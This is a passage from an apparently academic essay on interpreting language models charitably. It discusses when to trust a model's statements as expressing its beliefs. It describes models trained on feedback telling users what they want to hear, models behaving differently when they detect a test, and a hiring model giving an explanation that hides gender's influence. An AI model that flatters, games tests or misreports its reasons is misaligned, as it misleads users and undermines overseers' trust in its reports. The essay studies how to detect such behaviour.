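Behavioural measures can also fail in new situations, as the probes did. Friedman and Duede cite Sui and colleagues' finding that invented answers read more like stories than accurate ones do, and suggest using this as a warning sign. But a true account of a shipwreck also reads like a story. Friedman and Duede also mention that a model might behave differently when it detects a test, in which case internal evidence may be more useful than more tests of the same kind. They are right that internal methods need evidence from many contexts, but this doesn't show that these methods work at the wrong level. They accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, so much of the disagreement is about which kind of evidence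 should come first.

### When to withhold charity

Mara assumed that Ona was mostly right, mostly rational and sincere. An interpreter sometimes has reason to drop one of these assumptions and keep the others.

Training on human feedback can reward a model for seeming right. Herrmann and Levinstein say it makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. Suppose a model's raters believed that freezing kills germs and preferred answers that agreed. If the model now tells a cook the same thing, a charitable interpreter will say it has made an honest mistake. But the reward would explain the answer equally well if the model represented the claim as false. The interpreter should therefore give little weight to answers that raters would have liked whether or not they were true, and can give more to answers that the user plainly didn't want.

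A model may also be insincere. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker. An interpreter who suspects deception should therefore still assume that the model's beliefs are largely accurate and that it acts on them sensibly, but not that its statements express them. Herrmann and Levinstein's example is a model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. Its explanation may mention only experience and skills, although the applicant's gender affected the recommendation. Charity would favour accepting the explanation, since it makes the recommendation look reasonable. The interpreter should instead change the gender on the application and see whether the recommendation changes.

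Withholding charity is different from avoiding anthropomorphism, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* defines as the attribution of human-like properties to non-human things, whether or not those things have the properties. A customer who thinks a car dealer will say anything to make a sale is withholding charity from a human. Someone who says a chatbot contradicted itself out of spite is anthropomorphising it but isn't being charitable. An interpreter can also be charitable without anthropomorphising, for example by concluding that a model has correctly used a concept that people lack.

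The same paper coins the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a human-like mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. This is a useful warning against inferring too much from fluency, though the paper adds that attributing mental states to machines is not always a mistake. Even with good evidence that a model has beliefs, we still have to ask whether its statements express them.
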